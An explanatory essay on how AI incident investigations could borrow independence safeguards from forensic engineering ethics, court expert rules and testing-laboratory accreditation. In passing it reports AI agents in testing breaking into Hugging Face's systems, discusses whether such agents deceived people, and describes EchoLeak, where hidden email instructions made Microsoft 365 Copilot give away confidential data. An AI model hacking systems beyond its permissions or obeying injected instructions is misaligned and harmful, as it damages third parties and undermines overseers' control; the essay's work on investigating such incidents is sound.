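# Independent Investigation of AI Incidents: Lessons from Forensic Engineers and Testing Laboratories

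## Investigators, clients and conflicts of interest

An AI incident investigation examines why an AI system caused harm or exceeded the limits its developer had set. Engineers have done similar work on burst boilers, fallen bridges and crashed cars for well over a century, usually for clients with money or reputation at stake. Courts, professional societies and standards bodies have developed rules to keep that work honest, but AI has few such rules so far. The developer usually picks the outside investigator, sets the terms and holds the only complete record of what happened.

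Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, breaks into another company's computers. The victim can search its own servers to establish which accounts the intruder used and which files it opened, but it cannot see what task the agent had or whether the agent's written reasoning treated the break-in as permitted. That information is in the transcript, the stored record of one AI run with its inputs, actions and any written reasoning. The developer holds the transcript but also has the most to lose from an unfavorable finding, so others may doubt its account. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026, after agents it was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged the outside reviewers itself. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported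 that two lawyers objected to this arrangement because, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

### The people and the terms

A forensic engineer works out why something failed, often for use in a legal dispute. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2006) and the National Academy of Forensic Engineers share a definition that covers engineering in matters before the courts and in matters that "may possibly relate" to them, including arbitration. The technical standard ASTM *E2713-18* (2018) has nearly the same wording. The word "possibly" matters because an engineer examining a collapsed roof often cannot know whether anyone will sue, and has to handle the debris as if someone will.

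Most engineers who study a failure want to prevent the next one. *Engineer Expert Witness* contrasts this with forensic engineering, where other people may rely on the engineer's opinion to assign blame. Anyone who might be blamed and have to pay therefore has an interest in what the engineer concludes.

A testing laboratory measures a product or sample by a fixed method and reports the result, such as how much of a blow a helmet absorbs or how long a cable's insulation resists a flame. Its customer is often the manufacturer. Many laboratories are accredited, which means an outside body has formally recognized them as competent and impartial. Laboratories usually answer a narrower question than forensic engineers do, though an engineer may send a broken part to a laboratory and base an opinion on the results.

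A retained expert is chosen and paid by one party to a dispute. Many forensic engineers work this way, but accountants and software specialists can be retained experts too. "Third-party investigator" is a broader term for any person or body outside the developer that examines an incident, whoever appointed it. It could be a government agency, a court's own expert, or a nonprofit that the developer invited in. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "third party" alone who chose the investigator or on what terms.

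Scope means the dates, systems and questions open to the investigator. Custody means control over the evidence, including the power to copy, alter, delete or withhold it. A researcher who reads transcripts on a company laptop in the company's office has access to the evidence, but the company still has custody.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the clearest account of what that evidence includes: activity logs (the prompts, the material the agent read, its reasoning and its actions), documentation of the system and of recent changes to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories and voluntary reports and contain almost none of this. The paper's worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant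 give away confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, but an outsider could not tell from them whether the assistant had failed to separate the hidden instructions from a real user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, and the logs that could show which was correct were not public.

### Investigations, audits and evaluations

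Incident investigations differ from audits and safety tests, though news coverage often treats them as the same thing. An incident investigation works backwards from one event to its causes, while an audit checks whether a company meets a standard or whether a claim it has made is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for work that involves either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company is meeting the relevant standards. A pre-release evaluation is a narrower exercise that tests a model before the public gets it.

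A car's maker may be unable to explain why the brakes failed on a particular hill even if the car passed every crash test. Finding the cause would not certify the rest of the car either. Testing and investigation do inform each other, though, and Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a fresh review under any standing audit.

In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, proposed a list of questions for incident investigations, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some concern the behaviour itself: which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, and whether it tried to deceive people. Others concern the cause: whether a particular stage of training rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would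 remove it. So that investigators could answer these questions, METR wanted them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

A pre-release evaluation usually involves much less. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in that conclusion because it was then trying to become an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The point about timing is still correct, because the model mainly responsible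 was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test tied to release would not have been run on it.

When an AI system causes harm, investigators may also have to ask whether it did so intentionally. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for determining whether a model did harm by mistake, through lack of ability, or intentionally. The paper describes this as a neutral inquiry, but also says that a particularly important use is to build the case against models that really are misaligned, so as to justify an expensive response. That aim is reasonable, but it still favours one finding over another, so pressure on an investigator may not always favour the developer.

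### Five points of influence

In *Independence and Safety*, a piece about self-driving taxis, Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to report a particular outcome, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgment. He puts little weight on good intentions, since nobody can be expected to work routinely against their own interests. In one of his examples, no manager has pressed the assessor to approve anything, but the assessor holds a few million dollars in stock options that will be worthless without that approval.

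The definition is demanding because a client can distort a finding without asking anyone to say something false. The client can do so through the choice of investigator, the payment, the scope, the evidence or the publication.

A client can influence an investigation's findings by choosing who conducts it, even if the investigator is honest. Suppose a chemical tank ruptures and its manufacturer knows several good metallurgists. Most would begin with the welds, but one has spent a career on accidents that operators caused by overfilling. The manufacturer hires that one, who sincerely concludes that the operator overfilled the tank. The conclusion may be right, but the manufacturer could roughly predict it before the work began. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to stop AI companies from choosing favourable auditors in this way.

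An expert's findings can drift towards the side that hired the expert, without any intent to deceive. This is called the allegiance effect. Suppose a small consultancy earns half its income from one developer, and its draft report says that a safeguard "was inadequate". After a week of rereading, the lead investigator changes this to "could be strengthened", sincerely believing that the new wording is fairer. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considers it unethical for forensic engineers to accept contingency fees, which depend on the outcome of the case. An ordinary hourly fee is acceptable by that standard, but the consultancy would still depend just as much on its largest client.

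**Setting the scope.** A developer might ask an outside team to explain what an agent did between Monday and Friday of one week. The team's report could be accurate but omit that the agent had found the same security hole a month earlier and that an employee had written a warning about it, because both facts fall outside the dates. Readers would then think that the incident surprised everyone. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised this sort of concern about the Hugging Face case in a letter asking OpenAI why it had given its outside investigators data from only a limited period.

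**Controlling the evidence.** A client can skew the evidence without realizing it. Suppose a developer's staff search their archive for transcripts containing the word "exploit" and give the investigator the 500 they find. The search misses 200 other runs in which the agent did the same thing but called it "troubleshooting", and the investigator cannot tell from the sample that it is skewed. Evidence can also be lost because companies delete logs on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations of its usage policies, while some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

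Many developers ask for a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the investigator's published report. For example, if a report gave the number of customers whose data an agent copied, the developer could remove the figure as commercially sensitive. Every remaining sentence would be true, but readers couldn't tell whether the number was 3 or 30,000. Some contracts also let the developer veto the whole report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of this METR review. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. Such a disclosure is useful, but it can only appear on a review that the developer has allowed to be published.

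The hope of future work can also influence investigators, whatever the terms of the current job. A university team that spends a fortnight inside a developer's offices might replace a harsh section heading with a mild one because it badly wants to study the developer's next model, even if no money changes hands. This pressure is probably stronger in AI than in most engineering, because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and a researcher who loses the goodwill of one loses access to a good part of the field. After its work at OpenAI, METR acknowledged in a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

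Each of these powers also has a legitimate use. Someone has to choose the investigator and pay for the work, and an inquiry needs limits if it is to finish. Transcripts can contain users' private messages, and a report on a break-in can show other intruders how to repeat it. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate secrets, and they want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in a draft. But an outsider who sees only the finished report cannot tell whether a deletion protects a customer or the company. Outsiders usually cannot check the contract either. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant deep access through individually negotiated agreements whose terms the public rarely sees.

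### Two-sided disputes and one-sided reviews

Forensic engineers have always faced all of these pressures, but in a lawsuit the opposing side can counter them. If the tank manufacturer retains its favourite metallurgist, the injured operator's lawyers can retain another, who will start with the welds. That expert can ask to examine the same steel and point out what the first expert's report omitted. The lawyers can also question the manufacturer's expert under oath about fees and past work for the company. NSPE's *Forensic Engineering* leaves it to the presiding judge to assess the merits of the experts and their testimony.

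This process gives opponents who have a motive to find an expert's bias a chance to look for it, and experts who expect hostile questions have a reason to be careful beforehand. It does not make either expert neutral. It is also slow and expensive, many cases settle before anyone has tested the evidence in public, and a jury may not know which expert to believe when two confident ones contradict each other. Opponents sometimes act in bad faith, too. NSPE warns licensing boards that lawyers may use complaints against forensic engineers to gain an advantage in litigation.

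When a developer commissions a review, it picks the investigator and supplies the transcripts, and usually no expert with an opposing interest examines the same material. Journalists, rival researchers and senators can criticise the published report, but they can't see the evidence behind it. If the investigator missed something or softened it, only the investigator and the developer are in a position to notice. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find about their own incidents. Readers therefore have to rely on the investigator's competence and integrity, and on whatever the contract allowed the investigator to disclose about its terms.

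An opposing party can later challenge a one-sided review. On 29 September 2026 an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the group could ask the court for records that OpenAI has so far shown only to people it chose, and could hire an expert to read them.

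## Engineers hired for lawsuits and the rules that bind them

An engineer who testifies in a lawsuit works for one side, but the judge and jury also rely on the testimony. The NSPE code of ethics gives engineers two duties that sometimes conflict. They must act for each client as "faithful agents or trustees", but they must also be "objective and truthful" in reports and testimony and include "all relevant and pertinent information". NSPE has applied this last clause to expert reports.

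Suppose a crane collapses and injures a worker. The builder's lawyers hire an engineer, who finds that the builder's crew left out a bolt. The code forbids her to disclose a client's confidential affairs without consent unless the law or the code itself requires it, so she can't simply tell the worker's lawyers. She also can't sign a report that blames the wind and omits the bolt. She can tell the builder's lawyers what she found and decline to write the report they wanted. That keeps her from misleading the court, but it doesn't put her finding into evidence. Her position would change if the same crew had put up other cranes with the same fault, because engineers must put public safety first.

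The code's rule against contingent fees applies where they could compromise an engineer's judgment. An engineer who charges $300 an hour for 60 hours earns $18,000 whatever the jury decides. If the same engineer took 5 per cent of a $4 million award instead, the fee would be $200,000 for a win and nothing for a loss, which would give the engineer a financial reason to resolve doubtful measurements in the client's favour. The *Report on the Practice of Forensic Engineering* (2006), by a Colorado body called the Forensic Engineering Task Force, reproduces a stricter principle from the American Society of Civil Engineers, under which engineers do not give expert testimony on any contingent basis and are paid the same whatever their opinion or the outcome.

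### Opinions of the Board of Ethical Review

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the code to real and hypothetical cases that engineers, officials and members of the public send in. Several cases concern engineers who switched sides in a dispute.

In Case 82-6, the US government hired an engineer to study why a dam had failed. The government held a contractor responsible, and the contractor was claiming extra payment from the government. The contractor later hired the same engineer as its expert witness. The Board ruled this unethical, as NSPE recounts in a later opinion. An engineer who has gained specialised knowledge of a project for one client may not represent an opposing interest in it unless all interested parties consent, and nothing in the record showed that the government had consented. The Board also saw a danger that the engineer, when testifying, would have to give opinions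 based on first-hand knowledge of the dam, some of which was confidential.

What an engineer has learned from one side matters more than whether that side once hired him. In Case 94-9, an engineer agreed orally to reconstruct a traffic accident for a plaintiff, but the plaintiff's lawyer never signed the agreement or told him anything of substance. About two years later, the engineer accepted work from the defence in the same lawsuit. The Board allowed it, though it thought the engineer should have checked with the plaintiff's lawyer first.

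Case 85-4 is harder because the engineer had at first behaved well. A lawyer for an injured plaintiff hired him to write a safety report and testify. He concluded that the plaintiff was at fault and said he could not write a favourable report, so the lawyer paid him in full and ended the engagement. The defendant's lawyer heard about this and hired him to produce a "separate and independent" report. NSPE says the Board approved of his conduct up to that point because he had refused to be a hired gun. But the Board ruled the second engagement unethical. The plaintiff's side had shared documents with him in confidence, and the Board did not believe he could put them out of his mind and start again. It also thought he must have known why the defence wanted him. The Board would not say how long an engineer owes loyalty to a former client, except that the duty lasts throughout a single legal proceeding.

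The ruling has a good purpose, because lawyers would tell their experts much less if those experts could change sides. But a client who dislikes an engineer's findings can pay the bill, dismiss the engineer and look for another, and the code bars the first engineer from working for the opponent. The jury may then hear only the second engineer. An AI developer that commissioned a private review and disliked the result could do the same, and outsiders might never learn about the first reviewer. Returning the money does not release the engineer from this rule. In Case 96-7, NSPE's *Conflict Of Interest Returning Retainer Prior To Accepting Another Assignment*, an engineer returned both the retainer and the files before joining the defence, and the Board still ruled against him.

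In NSPE's Case 98-4, *Serving Plaintiffs and Defendants* (1998), a manufacturer hired an engineer to review documents in a patent dispute. Several years later she worked for a plaintiff who was suing the same manufacturer over an unrelated matter, and several years after that the manufacturer hired her for another patent case. At trial the opposing lawyer implied that this history was improper. The Board disagreed, holding that engineers owe no client "absolute devotion in perpetuity" and, because they are not advocates, need not divide into a plaintiffs' bar and a defendants' bar as lawyers do. According to the opinion, engineering codes once told engineers to avoid every conflict of interest, but the profession came to think this impossible and asked them to disclose conflicts instead. NSPE later added that an expert who hides past work for the opposing lawyer, or who is still doing such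 work, may have a conflict.

Experts in some fields work mainly for one side anyway. *Expert Asymmetry* (Granato, Callister and Pang, 2026) collected a decade of data on US securities class actions and found that nearly every expert worked mainly for plaintiffs or mainly for defendants. The defendants' experts charged at least 36 per cent more per hour.

Joint payment is one way to keep an expert from taking either side. NSPE's *Expert Witness* describes Case 03-12, in which a court designated one engineer as consultant to both a building's owner and its contractor, who were considering litigation. Each paid half the fee. The engineer found that the owner had supplied defective drawings and that the contractor had used inferior materials and done poor work, and divided the responsibility between them. The contractor then sued, after hiring another engineer who blamed only the owner and the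 original architect. The owner asked the joint engineer to testify and offered to pay all further fees. The joint engineer wrote to the contractor's lawyer, promised to testify in line with the joint report, and obtained a release.

The Board ruled that the joint engineer could testify for the owner. It likened the joint engineer to a court's technical fact-finder, and it did not think a contractor who had agreed to a joint expert should benefit from hiring a rival. It also held that the joint engineer had a duty to contact the contractor's lawyer, and that the rival had done nothing unethical by failing to consult the joint engineer. The two sides had split the joint engineer's fees equally while the report was being written, which removed much of the reason to please either side. That protection ended when the owner took over paying the joint engineer, but by then both sides had the findings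 in writing and could have spotted any later change.

The Board has harshly criticized the selective use of evidence. In Case 95-5, a city hired an engineer to test whether the piles under a dock were strong enough, and he reported that about 19 of the 90 were not. According to NSPE, he left out that the original driving records indicated those piles were several times stronger than necessary, and that his test equipment had failed. He had earlier explained that he had not looked at the records because they were "not in our scope of work". The Board called his selective use of data an egregious denial of an engineer's duties. So under the code, a narrow scope does not excuse an expert who ignores records that would contradict him.

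The duty to correct an error is more limited. The Board considered an engineer who discovered, while the lawyers were negotiating a settlement, that the data behind his report were wrong. The Board said he had to tell his own client's lawyer immediately, but it did not say that anyone had to tell the other side.

### Licensing boards and the problem of advocacy

An engineer can ignore all of these opinions and keep practising, because NSPE offers them as guidance. NSPE is a voluntary society and has no authority over an engineer who never joined.

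A state licensing board has far more power. The Colorado State Board of Licensure's rules, in the *Code of Colorado Regulations*, bind everyone who holds a licence. The Colorado Revised Statutes provide for disciplinary proceedings and set penalties for unlawful practice. An engineer who loses a licence can no longer legally practise in that state.

Colorado's board considered using this power against biased expert reports and found the task difficult. Engineers there had to report malpractice claims to the board, so its members regularly read the expert reports from those disputes. They felt that some were becoming "advocacy theses" for the client. Engineers had also complained that experts on the same construction project reached widely different conclusions. In March 2004 the board voted to set up a task force.

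As many as 35 people, mostly engineers and lawyers, came to the open meetings. Their proposals ranged from doing nothing to having the board form a tribunal to rule on which expert was correct. The Forensic Engineering Task Force conceded that ethics is "very difficult to regulate". It compared the state's rules with the civil engineers' principles and found that the rules already contained many of the principles' fundamental statements. The rules required engineers to be objective and truthful, and to begin any technical statement paid for by an interested party by identifying that party. A straw poll on whether to draft anything more split almost evenly.

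A committee of nine or ten people met about ten times over ten months. It proposed that an expert witness be "an advocate only of their professional opinion" and that engineers not let lawyers control or write their opinions. It also proposed that engineers not omit facts if leaving them out would mislead, and it proposed a guideline that differing opinions among reasonable engineers are not grounds for a complaint.

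That guideline is fair to honest engineers, who can disagree about why a foundation cracked, but a biased engineer can also use it as a defense. To discipline him, a board would have to prove that he did not believe his own opinion or that he left something out on purpose, and it would rarely know what he and the lawyer had discussed. The committee also attributed bias to the way lawyers hired engineers. They generally hired one in each specialty, who first advised them on the case and then testified in it. An engineer who has spent months helping to build an argument may find it hard to assess it impartially when testifying. The committee considered separating advice to lawyers from professional opinions of fact, but decided that this was not plausible and concluded that the board probably had little influence over how the legal system used engineers.

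Florida's engineering board has recently considered regulating how engineers investigate. It drafted a rule on what they must test and document when they evaluate damaged structures, often roofs in insurance disputes. A guest article in Insurance Journal (2026) gives an example of the behaviour behind the proposal. It describes an engineer who took a diagram from a NASA sheet about a disproven theory of airflow, cropped out the words saying the theory was disproven, and used the diagram in a report. The writer is not neutral, because he writes opposing reports in such disputes, but a board could check this allegation against the original sheet.

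A checklist can also penalise engineers who have done nothing wrong. In March 2026 the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law summarised a critique by Grindley Williams Engineering, which warned that engineers could be disciplined for missing a procedural step, for instance because a roof was unsafe to climb, even if their conclusions were sound. The draft also assumed that there was damage to record, which might discourage engineers from reporting that they had found none. The National Academy of Forensic Engineers (NAFE, 2026) supported clearer rules but thought the draft focused too narrowly on storms. The board declined to adopt the draft in May but may return to the subject.

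### What courts can do

In England, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules gives experts a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. In each report, experts must confirm that they understand and have complied with this duty, and must state the substance of all material instructions. An expert who signs a false statement without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. The client usually still chooses and pays the expert, so the rules work mainly by making experts' obligations explicit and requiring them to disclose their instructions.

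If both sides want expert evidence on an issue, an English judge can also direct them to use a single joint expert, and may choose the expert if they cannot agree on one. Both sides can send the expert instructions, and both are normally liable for the fee. A homeowner and a builder arguing over a damp wall would then pay for one survey between them, but there may be no second surveyor to look for the first one's mistakes.

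Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge in a United States federal court may admit expert testimony only if the side calling the expert shows that the testimony would help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably. Judges consider, for example, whether the theory can be tested and what its error rate is. This screening can keep out an invented method, but it is less effective against an expert who applies a respected method to facts selected to favor one side. According to an article in Insurance Journal, judges admit false engineering testimony simply because they do not know better.

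Opposing lawyers can expose such a selection through cross-examination if their side can afford an expert to tell them what to ask. Granato and colleagues argue that plaintiffs in class actions often can't, because their lawyers must pay for experts in advance and recover the money only if they win. Cross-examination can also make honest conduct look suspicious, as it did for the engineer in Case 98-4.

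Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert. The expert must share any findings with all the parties, each of whom may question the expert under oath, and in most civil cases the parties pay the fee in shares set by the judge. Judges seldom appoint experts. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about a fifth had ever done so, and about half of those had done so just once. Most judges thought appointment could be helpful, but they reserved it for unusual cases and were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. They also often realised too late that they needed help, and had trouble finding a suitable neutral person and arranging payment. The survey is old, but Granato and colleagues were still calling for more appointments in 2026.

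### The allegiance effect

Most of these rules work better against experts who knowingly slant their opinions than against those whose opinions shift toward the client's side without their noticing. It is hard to tell from data on real cases whether an expert's opinion shifted in this way, because the lawyer may have hired someone who already agreed with the client.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two by deceiving their subjects. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in return for later scoring case files for a fee. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training, and 108 came back three weeks later to do the work for up to $400. A lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes. He told half of them, chosen at random, that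 he worked for the prosecution, and the other half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at future work, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Everyone then scored the same sex offenders from identical files.

The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is scored out of 40 and requires the scorer to judge traits such as superficial charm. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, leaves less to the scorer's discretion. On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Among all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 per cent. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that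 large in that direction less than 3 per cent of the time.

The largest effect size was d = 0.85, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The difference was smaller on the more structured Static-99R, and RSOL Wisconsin notes that it was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

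The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the side itself influenced the scores. But the two sides' scores overlapped widely. In one case the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so nobody could tell from a single score who had hired the expert. The researchers found no trait that predicted which experts would drift toward their side, although those who worked for the state thought private practitioners were more vulnerable. The experiment also had no group working for a neutral client, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts raised their scores, the defence's lowered theirs, or both. The pressure was mild compared with real cases, where experts may spend weeks with the lawyers who hire them.

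Lawyers' choice of experts and experts' own preferences about whom they work for can add to the drift. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9 per cent would take capital cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution. They tended to oppose capital punishment more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence.

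Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that Sauerland and colleagues produced an allegiance effect by giving mock experts one-sided letters from a prosecutor or defence lawyer, but that Arbiyah and colleagues did not when they used the same materials. In Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assessed an ambiguous accusation of child abuse for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. Their ratings of the accusation's credibility did not differ significantly by client. However, when naming the most important evidence, those working for the defence leaned slightly more towards facts that undermined the accusation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from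 −1 to +1 and only just significant (p = 0.047).

Half of the participants in that study used a structured method in which they listed the evidence, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with every rival explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference, which suggests that a better template may not remove bias from AI investigations, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

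None of these studies tested engineers. Murrie told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that the pull is probably universal in professions that work for one side or the other, but he was stating an expectation, not a result. The stronger effect on the PCL-R suggests that drift depends on how much room there is for judgment. An engineer has little room for judgment when measuring a crack with a gauge, but more when deciding whether the crack came from a bad weld or from overloading. AI investigators may likewise have to count the files that an agent copied and decide whether its written reasoning amounted to deception.

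### What AI investigators lack

AI incident investigators don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for slanting a report. A reader who suspects bias can write a critical article, but no professional board can take a complaint, demand the investigator's notes and hold a hearing. Forensic engineers can be called before such a board, although boards rarely prove advocacy. Testing laboratories can lose their accreditation.

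An AI investigator hired by a developer outside a lawsuit also owes no duty to a court. No judge examines the investigator's methods before the public reads the conclusions, and no rule like England's Part 35 requires the investigator to state the developer's instructions.

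## Testing laboratories and the effect of who pays

A manufacturer that wants a safety mark on a toaster pays a laboratory to test it. If the toaster fails, the manufacturer can take its next product to another laboratory. The laboratory therefore has much the same commercial reason to please its client as a retained expert does, but usually no opposing expert examines its work. Customers and regulators rely instead on fixed test methods and on accreditors, who inspect laboratories and can withdraw the recognition that makes their certificates worth buying.

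### What accreditors require

The main standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (current edition 2017). It makes each laboratory responsible for its own impartiality and forbids it to let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and show how it has removed or reduced each one.

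Suppose one cable maker provides 40 per cent of a laboratory's income. The standard lets the laboratory keep the customer, but an accreditor would want to see that the laboratory had recognised the risk and acted on it, for example by having an engineer who never deals with the cable maker recheck the test results. Laboratories also have to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. If an organiser sends identical cable to ten laboratories and one reports much longer flame resistance than the other nine, that laboratory needs to explain the difference, whether it was caused by a faulty thermometer or a wish to please customers.

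Inspectors of lifts, pressure vessels and building sites often need more judgment than laboratory staff, so their work is more like an AI investigation. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a new edition of their standard, ISO/IEC 17020, came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies accredited to the 2012 edition have three years to move to it. The 2012 edition had three types of body. Type A was independent of everyone with an interest in the item, Type B was an in-house department that inspected only for its parent organisation, and Type C could belong to such an organisation and also serve outsiders. The new edition keeps Type A and puts all other bodies in "Type non-A".

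The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's national accreditor, sets out the independence conditions for inspection bodies. A Type A body, its staff and its parent company may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items the body inspects, or similar competing items. The body also may not share owners, directors or senior managers with a company that does any of these things, if the link could influence the outcome of an inspection. A non-A body has to separate its inspection work from its other work, and the same person generally can't both make and inspect the same item.

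An AI company that investigated a rival's model would fail the Type A test because it makes a competing product. A nonprofit that took a fee from the developer could pass. The conditions cover ownership, outside activities and contracts that give another company control, so an ordinary inspection fee doesn't breach them. The standard forbids paying staff in a way that influences results, such as a bonus for every pass, but the inspector's employer can still lose a client that is unhappy with a failed inspection.

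The confidentiality rules also favour the client. An inspection body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client publishes the information or agrees to its release. An accredited inspector of an AI incident would therefore, by default, report only to the developer. Other rules would improve AI investigations with little change. NATA lists duties to verify information that the client supplies, as far as its intended use requires, and to keep both the original and the amended version of any inspection record, with dates. An AI investigator who kept drafts this way could later show when a finding was softened from "was inadequate" to "could be strengthened", and who asked for the change.

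Koopman notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires an outside body to accredit the independence of anyone who assesses a life-critical system. He also warns that consultants who help a company prepare for an assessment lose their independence if they then carry out that assessment.

### The sample as received

A helmet maker that has to submit six helmets for testing can pick the six best. ISO/IEC 17025 addresses this by requiring disclosure. A laboratory that did not take the sample itself must state in its report that the results apply to the sample as received. It must also identify any data the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if those data could affect the validity of the results. Readers can see from the "as received" statement that they shouldn't treat six good helmets as proof about the 50,000 in the shops, but they can't see how the maker picked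 the six.

An investigator who reads transcripts that a developer has chosen could write: "Our findings apply to the 500 transcripts that the developer gave us. The developer found them by searching for the word 'exploit', and we have not seen the rest of its archive." The second sentence of the quotation goes further than the laboratory rule, which is necessary because two runs of the same agent can differ completely, while helmets from one mould are nearly alike. Such a statement would suit any report on the Hugging Face break-in that relied on transcripts selected by OpenAI.

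An investigator who draws the sample can estimate how often an agent deceived people. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 transcripts, and the investigator reads 300 chosen at random and finds no deception. If 1 per cent of the transcripts contained deception, the chance of drawing 300 without any would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the investigator could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. The same result would not support this estimate if the developer had picked the 300 transcripts.

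Even so, 1 per cent of that archive is 1,000 transcripts, and the worst incident of the year might be a single run. A random sample helps estimate how common a behaviour is but is likely to miss a rare event, so the investigator also needs targeted searches. The 2026 inspection standard requires a sampling plan wherever sampling affects the outcome, and a record of the method, the date, the people involved and any departure from the plan. For transcripts, that record would include the exact search terms.

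### Independence tests in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified versions of many products, including electrical equipment, and recognises the private laboratories that may certify them. Its rule, in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use it. OSHA (1995) explained that a financially independent organisation had to do the analysis and make the decisions, but that outsiders, including the manufacturer, could be involved in other work.

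For about twenty years OSHA enforced the rule with a numerical test. It presumed that a laboratory was under improper pressure if a manufacturer, or a major owner of one, owned more than 2 per cent of the laboratory. The laboratory could rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence. If it could not, OSHA could still recognise it subject to conditions.

According to OSHA (2014), the French investment company Wendel controlled Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, through a chain of subsidiaries and also owned part of Legrand, which makes electrical products. Curtis-Straus argued that Wendel did not run its daily operations. OSHA answered that a majority owner can replace a subsidiary's leaders or sell the subsidiary. In 2011 the agency proposed to refuse renewal, partly because it could not keep track of everything Wendel bought and sold. It had already turned down a laboratory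 owned by the manufacturer Emerson Electric for similar reasons.

Wendel sold the last of its Legrand shares in 2013, but OSHA still saw a risk because Wendel owned other manufacturers, including one that made industrial bakery ovens, and could buy more. In 2014 the agency renewed Curtis-Straus's recognition after the laboratory offered to pay an outside contractor to monitor its clients' mergers. The contractor also had to make sure that the laboratory tested nothing made by Wendel's companies, and that the products it failed were not made by those companies' competitors. OSHA acknowledged that Curtis-Straus was still not free of commercial pressure.

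OSHA objected to who owned Curtis-Straus, so it never had to prove that anyone had falsified a test. A similar presumption would help with AI investigations, where an outsider can rarely show that an investigator softened a particular sentence for a client. But OSHA took seven years to reach a decision after first raising its concern in 2007, and Curtis-Straus kept its recognition throughout, because a laboratory that applies for renewal on time stays recognised until the agency rules.

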